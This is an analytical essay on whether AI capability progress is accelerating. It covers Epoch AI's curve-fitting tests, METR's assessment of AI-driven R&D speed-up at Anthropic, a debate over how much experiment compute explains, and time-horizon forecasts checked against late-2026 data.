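
Epoch AI's April 2026 report gives better evidence because it tests how well different curves predict results they were not fitted to. It covers four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It then checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, added one more data point, and repeated the process.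 A curve that fits noise will usually predict badly, so this test guards against some of the false alarms.

Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line. The best predictor across those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The main conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

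WeirdML showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, so their speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

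More recent scores also fit the faster trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. From there, the record would have reached about 172 by early December 2026 at the rate seen after April 2024, or 167 at the slower average rate of 0.55 units a year. The actual record was 173. This favours the faster rate, but each score is uncertain by several points, so the slower rate can't be ruled out.

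### Reasoning training or AI help with research?

Reasoning training is the most likely cause of the 2024 speed-up. AI systems were not yet good enough to do much research, and Epoch AI's best fit separates reasoning models from other models. The estimated break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI introduced o1, but estimates of break dates are seldom precise. Epoch AI also points out that several changes arrived within months of each other, so the trend data cannot separate the effects of more reinforcement learning, more inference compute, and models that write out their reasoning.

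The cause of later gains is harder to identify. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026 and scored well above the earlier trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares several explanations. The jump could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have caught up after lagging on the index. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so the jump could also have come from an unusually large training run, which would bring future gains forward without changing the long-term rate. Models may also have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, but it did not publish the details.

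### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then investigated AI's contribution from inside Anthropic. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, its staff reviewed the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period began around the time of the 2024 break, so this would be a second speed-up.

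The estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

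Public models show little sign of a second speed-up. The record on Epoch AI's index rose 18 points, from 155 in December 2025 to 173 a year later, compared with about 16 points a year at the rate since April 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Including Anthropic's recent internal models, which outsiders cannot test, raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

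*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively credits about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Readers cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

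### How productive would researchers have to be?

If AI help did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, because they also need compute to test their ideas. A simple model, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed, makes this precise:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

L is research labour, from people and AI together, and E is experiment compute, the computation researchers use to try out ideas. If E stays on its earlier path, L must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5, to double the rate of software progress. A researcher at METR likewise guesses in a July note (2026) that overall progress would double at about a 3.5-fold gain in researcher productivity.

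*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a higher figure. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software progress must more than double in speed for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic study, assumes that software progress must speed up by a factor of 2 to 3 and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Labour must then grow by the square of that factor, or 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

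There is little direct evidence of such large gains. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely. In a later pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to achieve what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one task and did not measure the gain over working without AI.

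Agents working alone have done less well on problems that people have already worked on a lot. METR tested several on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than the agent. After more than $10,000 of spending, mostly on experiments, the best agents had horizons of at most about $3,000. METR concludes that agents working alone had no dramatic effect on progress in this contest, though they might still help people a great deal. The tests included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not the models behind Anthropic's latest estimates.

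### Tadepalli's reply

A given speed-up in software progress requires a much smaller gain in researchers' productivity if their experiment compute also grows. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did grow. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to increase experiment compute K-fold too. Doubling both inputs doubles software progress, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, AI's effect on labour contributes 55% of that gain and compute contributes 45%.

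Applying this split to the 80% of the speed-up that METR credits to AI attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to experiment compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can give researchers more chips for experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster.

The result depends on how much Anthropic increased experiment compute in response to AI. If it grew by a factor of K^s, AI's share of the joint effect is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45s):

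| Increase in experiment compute | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole speed-up, if other causes explain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| In full proportion (s = 1) | 55% | 44% |
| Less than a third of that (s = 0.31) | 80% | 64% |
| None (s = 0) | 100% | 80% |

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, lists the assumptions that Tadepalli thinks could justify METR's figure. The marginal cost of compute might rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Or Anthropic might have been slow to move chips to research, making less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Both cases correspond to the middle row, where AI's share is 80% only if AI and experiment compute explain the entire speed-up. Labour might also matter far more than compute, with exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute. Even then, AI's share would be 72% if other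 causes explained a fifth of the speed-up.

Tadepalli finds these assumptions implausible. Leading companies constantly reconsider how to divide their compute, and they spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a labour exponent below 0.55. The argument for a large compute contribution is reasonable, but it is an inference about what Anthropic should have done, not what it did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute. Such figures going back to 2024 would show whether experiment compute grew faster once AI began to help.

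Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. METR may have counted the extra experiments as an effect of AI, since they became worthwhile only when AI could help to design and run them. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask what would happen if one input stopped growing. In Tadepalli's example, AI help and additional compute together account for all of a twofold speed-up. Losing only the additional compute would reduce the speed-up to 2^0.55, or 1.46-fold, while losing only the AI help would reduce it to 1.37-fold.

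### How the cause changes a forecast

The simplest forecast extends the current trend. Kinniment and colleagues report a horizon of 27 hours for the best public models. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, that would grow to about 270 hours by November 2027 and about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, by November 2028.

That forecast assumes that whatever drives the trend continues at the same pace. Compute is the most likely input to slow down, since power and capital may limit its growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the consequences. They argue that software progress itself depends on growing compute, because researchers need more experiments to find each new improvement once they have found the easy ones. In the long run, with g for yearly growth in logarithms:

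growth in software efficiency = r × g(compute)

growth in the horizon = a × (1 + r) × g(compute)

The constants a and r don't change when compute slows, so the horizon's growth is proportional to compute's growth. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time eventually becomes twice as long. A forecaster who assumes that software improves at a fixed rate regardless of compute would predict a smaller slowdown.

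Suppose that growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the computing power of AI chips sold. On a logarithmic scale, compute then grows 57% as fast as before. These are the horizons that different assumptions imply, starting from 27 hours in November 2026:

| Assumption | Doubling time (months) | November 2027 (hours) | November 2028 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
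| The current trend continues | 3.6 | 270 | 2,700 |
| Compute slows, but software keeps improving threefold a year | 4.8 | 150 | 840 |
| Compute slows, and software slows in proportion | 6.3 | 100 | 370 |
| The boost from reasoning training ends and the 2019–2025 trend returns | 7 | 90 | 290 |

After two years, the highest forecast is more than nine times the lowest, although all four start from the same measurement. The third row probably exaggerates the early slowdown, because researchers would still have their existing chips and software progress would slow only gradually. Gains that depend on scale could also shrink when compute growth slows, which would affect the second row most.

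The fourth row assumes that developers can no longer increase compute for reasoning training as quickly as they did at first. So far there is no sign of such a slowdown in METR's doubling time.

AI help with research could also make the first row too low. In the equations of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, software progress cannot keep accelerating without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines when it could. In its calibration, progress can accelerate without growth in other inputs only if each additional point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. A rough estimate based on engineers' reports is about 9%. That estimate covers the period since the launch of coding agents, and the paper finds that the figure has been rising.

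Past data alone cannot show which forecast is right. In Epoch AI's April report, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of straight lines, but they diverge quickly when extended.

### Checking forecasts against late 2026

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made it possible to forecast time horizons from a capability score C:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a C of 2.65, this gives a horizon of about 3 hours. The average trend of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives 41 hours for November 2026, or 26 to 73 hours with the 95% interval for the trend. Starting instead in October 2025, when the researchers were writing, gives 28 hours, close to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report.

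The close match is partly a coincidence, because two errors offset each other. Capability rose faster than the forecast assumed, and the December record of 173 on Epoch AI's index corresponds to a C of about 3.62. For that score, the formula gives a horizon of 107 hours, about four times the reported figure.

The changed task set may explain the second error. The researchers fitted their formula to METR's original tasks, but the 27-hour figure comes from a new set with much longer and harder tasks. An earlier revision in January 2026 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, so new tasks can change the trend as well as the horizons.

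Cotra's forecasts have the same problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being below about 40 hours. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown from 12 hours in February to about 75 by November. On the new tasks, the best public models reach 27 hours, so the January forecast now looks quite accurate.

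The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Scores for Opus 4.6 and several other models on both sets would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks and allow a fair check of the forecasts made in 2025.
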